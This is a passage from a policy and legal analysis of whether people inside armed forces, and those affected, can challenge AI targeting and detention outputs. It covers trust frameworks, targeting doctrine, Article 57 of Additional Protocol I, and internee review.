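Traceability is probably the principle that helps an objector most. The Pentagon's five principles of 2020 are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's six principles of 2021 combine traceability with explainability, and Britain's defence principles of 2022 require the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs. In the warehouse case, someone auditing the data source would find that the tenancy record was 14 months old. But the traceability principle would be satisfied even if the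 auditor found this a month after the strike.

Governability, in the American and NATO lists of AI principles, includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is a blunt form of override, because an officer who thinks one nomination in 300 is wrong doesn't want to switch off the platform and lose the other 299. The system may also be working as its developers intended, even if it made the wrong nomination by relying on an old record.

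American weapons policy also relies on human judgement through Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even for the weapons it covers, the directive protects the judgement of the person who decides but has no procedure for a subordinate who thinks that person is wrong.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states commit to auditable methods, testing, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to deactivate systems. The declaration is not legally binding and creates no process for anyone to dispute an AI system's output.

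Britain has the same split between civilian and defence policy as Australia. In a 2023 white paper on regulating civilian AI, the government made "contestability and redress" one of five principles. Its five defence principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns these into duties for defence organisations, including appointing senior officers responsible for AI. An officer who doubts a system might write to one of them, but that is very different from getting a nomination held for an hour.

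A European case study shows how little these provisions can do once time runs out. The human factors annex to the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), part of the European Defence Agency's work on the subject, follows a fictional drone operator. Her armed drone can complete an attack on its own if jamming cuts the signal, but it can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar vehicles and its processing power is limited. She therefore keeps autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. Near the enemy, she turns it on and confirms an armoured personnel carrier as her target. A teammate, who also has reports from a second drone, confirms that the carrier is still some distance from friendly forces. Her video feed cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the carrier, and after that nobody can call off the attack.

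The working group proposes settling the rules of engagement and the recovery actions in advance, which it calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach. Any challenge would also have to come in advance. The teammate is well placed to make one, with separate evidence and a chance to speak before she confirms, but the scenario gives the teammate no power to stop her. The working group would also like the interface to estimate how likely the drone is to track and hit its target in the current conditions, which here include large dust clouds. That estimate would give either of them something specific to object to.

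### RUSI's five trust points

Lists of principles don't explain whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argue that it can't make up for a complete absence. They identify five "trust points" in military decision-making with AI: the purpose of using it, the data that go in, the process that handles the data, the outputs, and the organisation around the system. These multiply:

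overall trust = purpose × data × process × outputs × organisation

The formula multiplies five scores, so trust is zero if any one of them is zero. Balis and O'Neill give no scale, but values between 0 and 1 show how one low score affects the result. If the data score 0.5 and the other four points score 0.9, the average is 0.82 but the product is only 0.33. The formula is best read as a warning, not a measurement, because even five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, and nobody has shown what 0.59 of trust would mean in practice.

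Someone could object at any of the five points. A planner may object to the purpose, such as using a logistics tool for targeting, while the officer who knows about the lease is objecting to the data. Because the five points are multiplied together, a commander can't answer the officer by pointing to the excellent process or the system's past outputs, since neither makes up for worthless data.

Balis and O'Neill found that people in British defence had high confidence in their AI decision support systems, partly because the algorithms were simple and the few users had either helped develop them or knew the people who did. Trust based on knowing the developers weakens as use spreads; few of Maven's 100,000 users, for example, can know its developers.

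A retired French colonel gave Balis and O'Neill an example from before AI. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army restored that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random. The supervisor then had a strong reason to listen to complaints, because he might be given a faulty parachute himself. The same arrangement is not possible for a targeting system, because its supervisors are not in the buildings it selects as targets.

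RUSI's paper is more supportive of challenge than most official texts. Balis and O'Neill want operators to be "constructive critics" of their systems and commanders to be able to challenge them. They also suggest checking a system's "continuing trustworthiness" after it enters service, much as aviation authorities check that aircraft remain airworthy.

Some of their other proposals could make decisions harder to challenge. They expect headquarters to become smaller and flatter, because companies have found that AI works better without layers of managers who each check and authorise data before releasing it. Removing each layer also removes someone who might have objected. However, they expect headquarters to keep some spare staff and checking processes to compensate for the AI's weaknesses.

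They also mention commanders who reject intelligence and ask for more until it supports what they already believe. A procedure for contesting outputs could help such a commander as much as a careful analyst, which is a good reason to require evidence from senior objectors too.

The paper is based on published research and interviews and builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company. Balis and O'Neill did not test whether forces that strengthen all five points make better decisions.

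### Pfaff's "fit"

A plan is harder to dispute than a label, which a person can compare with the thing it describes. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that militaries judge plans and predictions by their reliability, a standard that suits labels. Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs research at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as a basis for trusting a classifier. If it labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check, and developers can retrain a faulty model. But a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed because of a coincidence. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no such answer.

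For mysteries, he proposes judging the "fit" of the whole arrangement of people, models and data with its environment. Fit has three parts. Representational fit is how accurately and intelligibly the system presents the situation. Inferential fit is whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations of it. Adaptive fit is whether they revise those explanations and their decisions as results come in.

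Pfaff's longer monograph on the same argument, *Fighting with Data* (2026), describes the reasoning involved as abduction, or inference to the best available explanation. In his example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles as unusual because they are too far apart for a defensive position and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint, or that it is protecting something valuable such as air defences. They then look for radio signals and supply movements that would support either explanation. To measure plausibility, Pfaff would have staff list the competing hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how far each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence.

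Freiesleben and colleagues' grounds for reversal compare a decision with a correct one, but nobody yet knows the correct forecast of enemy intentions. An objector can still add a hypothesis that the system left out, or produce evidence that its leading explanation can't account for. Suppose the model's output is that the vehicles are spread out to avoid detection. An engineer who knows that the valley floor is waterlogged could reply that they are parked on the only dry patches. Her reply wouldn't prove the model wrong, but it would give the commander a rival explanation to test.

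Real outputs can mix puzzles and mysteries. The ICRC's 85% figure for an enemy tank covers both the vehicle's type, a puzzle that a better photograph might settle, and its intentions, which are closer to a mystery. A staff officer would need to separate the two before she could tell which kind of objection to make.

Pfaff also adopts a measure that could discourage people from challenging a system's recommendations. "Cognitive resonance", which he takes from the researchers Putnoki and Orosz, rates from 0 to 1 how closely those recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A system that always recommended what a commander already wanted and expected would score 1. Pfaff warns that trusting outputs because they agree with experience can reinforce people's biases, so a force would be unwise to maximise this score alone.

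He expects soldiers to spend more of their time challenging machine output. He also observes that people trust tools they don't fully understand partly because of a professional culture of checking and challenge. He doesn't say who rules on a challenge, and the decision to act depends on the commander's own threshold. The measures are proposals, and no force has yet shown that they improve decisions.

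Pfaff acknowledges a problem about accountability but doesn't resolve it. Commanders may avoid systems they can't fully understand if the army holds them responsible for what they should have known, but they can use a system's opacity as an excuse if they are responsible only for what they could have known. A record of challenges would help, since a commander who received a written objection can't later claim that nobody could have known.

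### McFarland on trust and legal control

Pfaff and RUSI consider how much trust a system deserves, while McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, examines how much the law allows. He observes that engineers usually try to make people trust AI to the right degree, whereas diplomats negotiating about autonomous weapons almost never mention trust. The diplomats discuss control, including limits on where and how long a weapon operates and the ability to deactivate or override it.

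Some research on organisations treats trust and control as substitutes, so that a manager who trusts an employee more can supervise less, while other research holds that they reinforce each other. McFarland suggests that the law should set limits on what AI systems do without interfering too much in how designers meet them, and that designers should then ensure that operators never need to trust a system beyond those limits.

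Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Software might count the people in a courtyard, and he might reasonably trust the count because the system has counted well before. If it instead combined the count and the legal judgement into a single approval, he would have to trust it with a decision that the law leaves to him, even if ten thousand earlier approvals had no known mistakes. On this view, a good track record can justify fewer checks on the count, but the commander still needs to question the judgement.

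McFarland's proposal depends on limits that lawyers mostly haven't written yet. He says that existing law barely addresses the relationship between people and the weapons they operate, and that the research he draws on about trust and control concerns relations between people. He doesn't discuss who should be able to challenge an output.

### Does a trust framework need contestability?

None of these sources sets out a full argument that trust frameworks need contestability, but they supply most of its premises:

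1. A trust framework is meant to make reliance on AI justified, and people rely on particular outputs in particular conditions.
2. Testing before use cannot rule out errors in particular outputs.
3. Some of the evidence of those errors is in the hands of people who were not involved in building or testing the system, and some of it appears only when the system is in use.
4. This evidence can correct a decision only if the person who has it can put it to someone with the power to change the result.

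A framework without such a route therefore leaves people relying on some outputs that their own colleagues could have shown to be wrong.

How often people hold useful evidence is a factual question, and the answer will vary a lot. An intelligence officer who has studied a town for a year will often have evidence that a model lacks. An operator who gets all her information from the same platform may have nothing extra, so her challenges would add little. The argument also supports only challenges by people who can take part before a decision is final, so it gives the wholesaler no right to a hearing after the strike.

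Someone could reply that testing before use is enough, just as soldiers rely on the manufacturer's tests instead of contesting each cartridge. Testers have time, equipment and known right answers, whereas objectors in a headquarters may be tired, biased or mistaken. Balis and O'Neill accept that rigorous testing may be enough to deploy advanced systems even when people can't follow the systems' reasoning. If a system is right more often than the people who challenge it, their challenges could make its results worse.

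The comparison with cartridges is misleading because a target nomination, unlike a cartridge, includes a claim about who is in a building. That claim can become false overnight even while the software works perfectly. Testing also can't cover every case. Devitt and colleagues report that traditional testing defines the right response for every anticipated condition, which is impossible for AI because there are too many combinations. Ten conditions, such as weather, season and camera angle, with ten possible values each, produce 10 billion combinations, which would take about 317 years to test at one per second. Testers instead try a sample of the combinations, which gives them an error rate.

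An error rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations and 98% are right, as testing predicted, which leaves 20 wrong. Staff dispute 100 nominations, including 12 of the wrong ones. Reviewers uphold 10 of those 12 objections and mistakenly uphold 9 of the other 88. This reduces the number of wrong nominations from 20 to 10, but the force also loses 9 good ones and spends time on 100 reviews. Most of the objections were mistaken, yet the process halved the number of wrong nominations because reviewers examined the evidence before deciding. If they had accepted every objection, the force would have lost 88 good nominations to remove 12 wrong ones.

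The objection is right that challenges can't replace testing. Without test results, a reviewer can't tell how much weight to give the output against the officer's photograph. It is also right that some decisions leave no time for a challenge, such as automatic defence against an incoming missile, where a person who steps in may only make things worse. People have to raise their doubts about those decisions earlier, when they set the rules for using the system.

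### Less time to object

American policy is now reducing the time for testing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give its users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If models are tested less before use, users will have to find more of the errors themselves, which strengthens the case for giving them a way to report and dispute outputs. But frequent model updates leave them less time to learn where each model goes wrong. The strategy also calls for contracts that permit any lawful use, so suppliers will be less able to object to particular uses.

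Faster planning has a similar effect. A British army brigadier told Balis and O'Neill that one brigade had used AI to make parts of its planning ten times faster during a deployment. Balis and O'Neill warn that people may eventually be unable to keep up and will monitor decisions instead of making them. If a ten-hour planning step is cut to one hour, someone who would have objected in the fourth hour has to object within 24 minutes.

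## Who inside the armed forces can challenge an output, and how?

Armed forces had ways to stop a doubtful strike long before they used AI, and those procedures still apply. An intelligence officer who thinks a targeted warehouse now belongs to a food wholesaler can raise her doubt with several people, but published doctrine does not specifically assign any of them to rule on an AI output.

| Procedure | Who may object | Grounds | Who decides | What the objector sees |
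|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and validation | Intelligence analysts and targeting staff | Weak intelligence, or a strike that is unlawful or serves no objective | The commander or a delegate | The target folder, with some of its sources |
| No-strike list | Anyone who notices the entry | The target is on the list | The authority that keeps the list | The entry and the location |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Analysts trained in the method | Too much expected harm, or wrong figures | A commander senior enough for that level of harm | Location, weapon and population figures |
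| Legal advice | The legal adviser | Unlawfulness | The commander | Usually the finished nomination |
| National veto | An ally's representative | That nation's law or policy | That nation, for its own forces | Whatever the lead nation releases |
| Abort | Aircrew or a controller on the ground | The scene looks wrong or unsafe | Whoever calls the abort | A live view, rarely the output |
| Red team | Staff whom the commander appoints | Faulty assumptions in a plan | The commander | The plan and its reasoning |
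| Refusal | The person who receives the order | Manifest unlawfulness | That person, and later perhaps a court | The order |

Most of the doctrine behind this table predates routine use of AI outputs and does not specify how much of an output a reviewer should see. The last column is therefore inferred from the documents and views each person normally works with.

### The target folder

In the American system, a nomination comes in an electronic target folder, which describes the target and the intelligence behind it. The rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, whose 2016 edition includes a sample checklist for developing a target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, notes that the Joint Chiefs warned in bold that a lack of diligence at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

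A Pentagon targeting rule reported in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives staff a reason to send a target nomination back. They should not vet a folder that lacks at least minimal entries on collateral damage and "intelligence gain/loss", meaning the intelligence the force would lose by destroying the target. For example, a radio station that reveals enemy plans may be more useful intact.

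This rule detects blank fields but not wrong ones. The warehouse's tenancy record counts as complete even though it is 14 months old. If software filled in every field automatically, every folder would pass, and staff would lose the warning sign they used to get when a colleague couldn't find anything to write.

Vetting is still the intelligence officer's best opportunity to challenge an output. Analysts at this stage can see at least some of the supporting intelligence, their job is to question it, and there may be days left before the strike. Afterwards, a targeting coordination board usually reviews the nominated targets as a group, and the commander approves a list. By then, a junior officer would probably need her section head to raise the objection for her.

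These procedures also cover only some of the fighting in a war. NATO's current targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9(B)*, excludes close combat and does not limit self-defence. A platoon that relies on AI labels in its drone footage during a firefight has no target folder or targeting board, and probably no lawyer.

### No-strike lists and civilian harm

An objection is easiest to make when the target is on a no-strike list. The objector only has to show that a hospital, for example, is on the list, not that the model was wrong about it. According to a German reservation to NATO's 2016 doctrine, the listed entities are designated by the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body. Germany wanted to make clear that the Council may designate them for policy reasons, so striking a listed entity does not always violate the law. An officer can therefore object successfully to a strike that would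 have been lawful.

A no-strike list protects only the places on it. Hospitals, embassies and religious sites are obvious candidates, but a rented warehouse is not. If the officer can't get the warehouse listed, she has to argue about the facts.

Forces also estimate the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians. Under the American method, they answer a series of questions, each of which gives someone a chance to object. They first ask whether they can positively identify the target, then what lies within range of the weapon's effects and whether a different weapon or timing would reduce the harm. If civilians remain at risk, analysts estimate how many, and the commander considers whether that number is excessive and whether to refer the decision to a higher authority.

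Training slides by Van Hoofstat (2017) include a sample target, a headquarters, with the entry "CDE 5 (D:250, N:12)". Level 5 of collateral damage estimation is an estimate of casualties, and the two numbers appear to be casualties by day and by night, because the slide restricts the attack to night-time. A person with local knowledge could dispute the 12. A food wholesaler, for instance, may load its lorries before dawn, so an estimate that assumes its building is empty at night would be far too low.

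A more basic weakness is that the estimate depends on the classification being right. Analysts who believe an army unit occupies the warehouse will look for civilians in the surrounding houses and may not count the packers inside. The same error that put the building on the list then makes the estimate too low, so a low figure should not reassure anyone who doubts the classification.

### Lawyers and allies

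Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser can say that a strike would be unlawful, but the commander makes the decision. Overruling a lawyer in writing is risky for a commander's career, so the advice has more force than its formal status implies.

The adviser may not be shown enough to challenge an output. Van Hoofstat's sample slides summarise the intelligence by type, for example as "HUMINT/SIGINT" (human sources and intercepted signals), without giving dates or identifying individual reports. A lawyer reading such a slide could not tell that a model had classified the building, or that it had used an old lease. The slides are teaching examples, not doctrine, and a real adviser can ask for the full folder, but she has to suspect something first.

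In a coalition, each nation can also keep its own forces out of a strike through its representative at the headquarters, who holds what allies call a "red card". The representative can use this override without persuading anyone, so it works even when the evidence is uncertain. However, it binds only that nation's aircraft, and the lead nation may carry out the strike with its own, even if the objection was factually right.

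Allies may also see less information than the lead nation's staff. If the United States releases the location and the type of intelligence but not the model's score or the tenancy record, the red-card holder can check the nomination against national law but can hardly check whether it is accurate.

### Aborting, red teaming and refusing

Once an attack is under way, the people carrying it out may be the only ones who can stop it. In close air support, where aircraft attack near friendly troops, either the aircrew or the controller on the ground can call an abort by radio, and whether they were right is discussed later. Aircrew and controllers often have fresh evidence, such as the sight of a food company's lorries in the target's yard, even if they know nothing about the model.

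Doctrine differs on how late the final identification has to be. In another reservation to NATO doctrine, Italy maintains that only dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during an operation, always requires forces to positively identify the target during the execution phase. For a strike planned days ahead, someone may have identified the target well before take-off. If the crew then releases a guided bomb at coordinates from high altitude, they may see nothing that would make them call off the strike.

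A red team is a group that a commander appoints to find weaknesses in a plan or an assessment. It usually has time and access to the reasoning, but it can only advise, and it rarely looks at single targets. It could usefully examine why a model keeps nominating warehouses as targets, but would need its own sources to do so. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people lose the different perspectives that would let them recognise what their shared models miss. A red team that queries the same model as the planners may well agree with them only because both rely on that model.

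As a last resort, a soldier can refuse an order. Many countries' military law requires soldiers to disobey orders that are manifestly unlawful. The Israeli military court that tried border police for the 1956 killing of villagers at Kafr Qasim described such an order as having a "black flag" flying over it. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but an order to bomb a building that the target folder describes as an army depot is not, even if the folder is wrong, because the person who receives the order can't see the error or illegality. The duty to refuse therefore offers almost no protection against false outputs, and a soldier who refuses on a hunch risks punishment.

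### Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions that an attacker must take. Its main provisions for contestability are these:

- Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
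- An attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the harm would be excessive.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Verification can therefore be far more thorough before a strike on an ammunition dump that will still be there next week than it can under fire.

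The article's text gives nobody a right to object to an AI output and creates no reviewer. A state could argue that it verifies targets in other ways, such as with a second sensor or a second team of analysts, and that it has no duty to hear from every officer who disagrees. The states that negotiated the article in the 1970s weren't thinking about software that classifies buildings.

It is hard to comply with the article if people can't raise doubts. Suppose the intelligence officer has last week's photograph and the strike is six hours away. A commander can't feasibly ask thousands of people what they know about each target, but letting someone who already has contrary evidence report it takes little effort. If a force could easily set up a way to receive such reports and doesn't, it has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

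The duty to cancel an attack supports the same conclusion. The treaty requires cancellation when something "becomes apparent", without specifying to whom. If it meant only to the commander, a force could avoid the duty by keeping the commander badly informed, which can't be a good-faith reading. Evidence that is apparent to a staff officer therefore has to be able to reach someone who can stop the attack in time.

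Article 57 arguably requires a basic form of contestability for attacks when time allows. The staff concerned would need to know about the target nomination, have somewhere to send contrary evidence, and be able to reach a person with authority to hold the strike. The article does not require that person to be independent of the original decision, give reasons, or let the objector rerun the model. It also doesn't apply to decisions other than attacks, such as promotions or supply plans.

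### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available when it was made, not by what turned out to be true. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the "reasonable commander" standard.

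For AI outputs, most of the difficulty is in deciding what information was "available". A written objection on the commander's desk is plainly available to him. The date on the tenancy record probably is too, if he could have opened it with one click, but the model's error rate on rented buildings isn't if the developer never measured it. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for Danish defence policy, want Denmark to use more AI in command, and they recommend giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks for them to meet the standard. Their advice implies that a commander who has only a score may be unable to act as a reasonable commander would.

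The standard nevertheless gives armed forces little incentive to invite challenges, because a commander who receives fewer objections knows less, which makes it harder to show that he acted unreasonably. A court could respond that a reasonable commander would have asked. That reasoning works well when the commander ignored an obvious warning, such as an old date on the screen, but much less well when the whole organisation was built so that doubts never reached him. The standard depends on information travelling upwards, but only Article 57, read as above, requires a force to make sure that it does.

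### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified Additional Protocol I. Neither side in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran therefore had a treaty obligation to follow Article 57.

Customary international law still binds them. It arises from what states generally do because they believe they have to. In a 2005 study, the ICRC found that the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend attacks bind every state. Its version of the duty to cancel or suspend is slightly weaker than the treaty's because it requires an attacker only to do everything feasible. The US government criticised the study's methods and doesn't accept every part of the Protocol as custom.

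The United States imposes similar duties on itself. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and since a 2023 revision it has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This presumption helps an objector because it puts the burden on those who want to strike. But a score of 0.92 is also information, and the manual doesn't specify how much information is enough to overcome the presumption. An American officer therefore has a similar argument for a basic form of contestability, but she can't base it on the treaty.

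### What a formal approver needs

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) paraphrases one witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, as concerned about approvers who lack the information, time or ability to challenge what a system gives them. The official hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none representing the armed forces. The witnesses gave expert opinion on what approval should involve and did not measure how American approvers behave.

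The three conditions are useful for assessing the older procedures. People at the vetting stage tend to have the best information, but they can't approve a strike. The commander has that authority but may see only a summary. The aircrew have fresh information and can abort, but they have only moments to do so.

AI has changed the time available for a challenge more than any other condition. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. A single board reviewing them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. A force can convene more boards or postpone less urgent targets, but it doesn't have to, because the six-step American targeting cycle has no time constraints, as Eunomia Journal notes. Staff therefore have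 no deadline, but there is also no minimum period for review. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had shortened targeting timelines, which he presented as an achievement.

To dispute an output, a commander needs to be able to send it back with a question and have staff who can answer it. If he doubts the warehouse nomination but can only approve or reject it, he must either risk killing the packers or pass up what may be a real depot. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a discussion exercise created with Britain's defence research laboratory, describes a system that recommends battlefield decisions and frees up several staff officer posts. In its worst case, the commander orders a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements. The exercise recommends that the system flag its uncertainty and require extra validation,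 and it holds the commander ultimately accountable. These measures are sensible, but the system may have replaced the officers who knew where the civilians were.

Lawmakers and campaigners have mostly focused on the approver. In a June 2026 letter about the annual defence bill, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for approvers to have enough time and information to exercise genuine judgement. H.R. 9729, a House bill from July, would make the Pentagon identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force by AI-enabled systems, so an objector would at least know whom to call to stop an attack. For intentionally lethal uses, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). Because of the word "or", approval alone could meet that requirement.

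The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. The directive is the main US policy on autonomy but has not covered decision support systems, and the draft would begin to change that. It is unclear how much protection the directive now gives. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently removed the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still cited that requirement in June.

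### Does a challenge weaken unity of command?

An officer could reasonably object that contestability undermines unity of command, the principle that one commander has authority over, and responsibility for, all the forces working towards an objective. If any analyst can hold up a nomination, authority spreads to people who aren't responsible for the operation. Subordinates might use technical doubts to obstruct a plan they dislike, and troops who hear that the staff disputed an order may carry it out half-heartedly.

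Armed forces already distinguish dissent before a decision from dissent after it. Under *Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' basic doctrine, subordinates have a duty to give their honest professional opinion until the commander decides, even if it contradicts the commander's view. Once the commander has decided, they must support the decision as if it were their own. The Marines are known for strict discipline, yet they evidently don't regard disagreement before a decision as a threat to command.

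American army staff work has an even closer precedent. An officer who prepares a decision paper must seek agreement from the other staff sections concerned. A section that disagrees records a "nonconcurrence", and the author responds in writing. The commander receives the recommendation, the objection and the response before deciding. This procedure would need little change to cover an AI output. The objecting officer would record that the lease had ended, the targeting staff would have to reply, and one person would still be in command.

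An AI output is also advice rather than an order, so an analyst can dispute the software's classification of a warehouse without disobeying a superior. If doing so feels like insubordination, people have probably begun to treat the advice as a command, which threatens the commander's authority more than the analyst does. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* says that organisations must reinforce the expectation that human judgement defines command authority under all conditions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat likewise argue that automation bias replaces judgement with deference. Their argument is conceptual and based on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, but Pentagon investigators had already named excessive reliance on Maven as one factor in what went wrong in the Iran campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*.

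The unity-of-command objection does have force against a hold that the commander cannot lift, because it would give a junior officer a veto over a strike. Coalitions accept such vetoes from red-card holders because allies would otherwise not take part, but no such bargain exists within a national staff. The commander should therefore be able to lift a hold after reading the evidence, except where the law requires cancelling the attack. Forces may not have time for even that before an urgent strike, but that problem has little to do with unity of command.

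## Can the people affected by a decision appeal?

A staff officer can dispute an AI system's output because she sees it before anyone acts on it. The people a decision affects usually find out afterwards, if at all, and whether they can appeal depends on what the armed forces did to them. Interned civilians have a treaty right to a review, and a soldier who loses a security clearance can follow a written procedure. If an air force bombs a wholesaler's warehouse, the wholesaler can report the strike but may not get a reply.

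### Interned civilians

Internment is detention for security reasons without a criminal charge. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, a state at war may intern foreign civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Article 43 entitles them to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible, and at least twice a year if they remain interned. In territory the state occupies, it may intern civilians only for "imperative reasons of security". Article 78 gives these internees a right of appeal, followed by a review every six months if possible.

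This is the best protection that anyone outside the armed forces has. The internee knows he is in custody, the board can change the result, and release still helps him months later. But he may not have the information he needs to argue his case. The law professor Ashley Deeks notes in *Predicting Enemies* (2018) that the Convention provides for appeals but doesn't expressly require the detaining state to share its threat information with the internee. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I partly fills this gap by requiring captors to tell detainees promptly why they are in custody. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it announced in 2011 that it would apply the article's principles to people it detains in wars between states.

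No army is publicly known to let an algorithm decide whom to detain. Jelena Pejic, a former legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that there is hardly any public record of AI use in wartime detention beyond biometrics such as fingerprint and iris scans. Deeks expects armies to adapt the risk-scoring software that American courts use for bail and parole. They would have many cases to use it on, since US forces detained at least 150,000 people in Iraq and Afghanistan.

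A risk score would change what the internee has to answer. A board normally considers what the internee himself did, and the law requires it to judge each civilian on his own conduct. A score instead reflects how people with similar characteristics behaved after their release. The internee can show that he was never at a particular market, but he can't dispute what other people did. In a later essay, Deeks (2019) gives three replies to a judge who told her this was unfair: the software may predict better than people do, an officer would still make the decision, and judges already rely on their memories of similar defendants. These are fair points in favour of using a score, but they don't give the internee a way to contest it, just as he has no way to contest a judge's hunch.

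Suppose an army holds 1,000 internees, of whom 100 would attack its forces if released. A model gives high risk scores to 80 of those 100, but also to 180 of the 900 who are harmless. Only about 31% of the 260 people with high scores are dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with "imperative reasons of security". Of the 740 with low scores, 20 are dangerous, or less than 3%. The model therefore provides weak evidence for holding someone but quite strong evidence for releasing him. Deeks raises the possibility that the army could release anyone with a low score by default, unless an official makes a compelling case against it, which would suit such a model.

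The army would also have trouble discovering that 180 of its high scores were wrong. If it keeps all 260 people in custody, none of them attacks anyone, and none can show that he wouldn't have if released. Hackett and Comninos (2025), who work on detention at the ICRC, suggest "shadow testing", in which a system runs alongside real operations without influencing them and experts assess its outputs later. They value this mainly because it puts no detainee's rights at risk. Shadow testing would expose errors about people whom the army releases anyway, but not about those it keeps.

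Some of the errors would come from the data. A civilian court's software counts convictions, for which a prosecutor had to prove guilt, but an army would have to rely on intelligence reports and behaviour, whose meaning varies from place to place. Deeks observes that owning a weapon reveals little about a man in Afghanistan or Yemen, because so many men there carry one. An internee could quickly explain this to a board, but only if somebody told him that the weapon had raised his score.

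Hackett and Comninos warn of a "double black-box effect", in which the detaining authority can't fully follow how the system reached its recommendation and then withholds part of what it does know for security reasons. They conclude that using a system that can't give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with the law. Eric Loomis, a defendant in the United States, couldn't examine how the software weighed his answers, even though he had a lawyer and several levels of appeal, because its maker treated this as a trade secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case.

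Biometric matches are easier to dispute than predictions about an internee's future. If software links his fingerprint to a bomb, a board can take the print again and ask a second examiner to compare it, but the board cannot check a prediction that way.

All of this applies to wars between states. The treaties on civil wars and other non-international conflicts do not require periodic review. The United States nevertheless created review boards for detainees in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo, but a later government could abolish such boards more easily than it could leave the Geneva Conventions.

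### Captured fighters

A state may hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end. It holds them because of their status rather than anything they might do, so a risk score is mostly irrelevant. They have no periodic appeal, but they may dispute their status, which also decides whether a captor can prosecute them simply for having fought.

Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention covers people who have committed a belligerent act and whose right to prisoner-of-war status is in doubt. They keep the Convention's protection until a "competent tribunal" has decided their status. Under the US Army's regulation on prisoners, the tribunal consists of three officers, who decide by majority which account is more likely to be true. The captive may attend the open sessions with an interpreter, testify or stay silent, question witnesses, and call his own if they are reasonably available. For example,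 a cook captured with a militia could ask for the owner of the restaurant where he works to testify, if the owner is nearby and willing to come.

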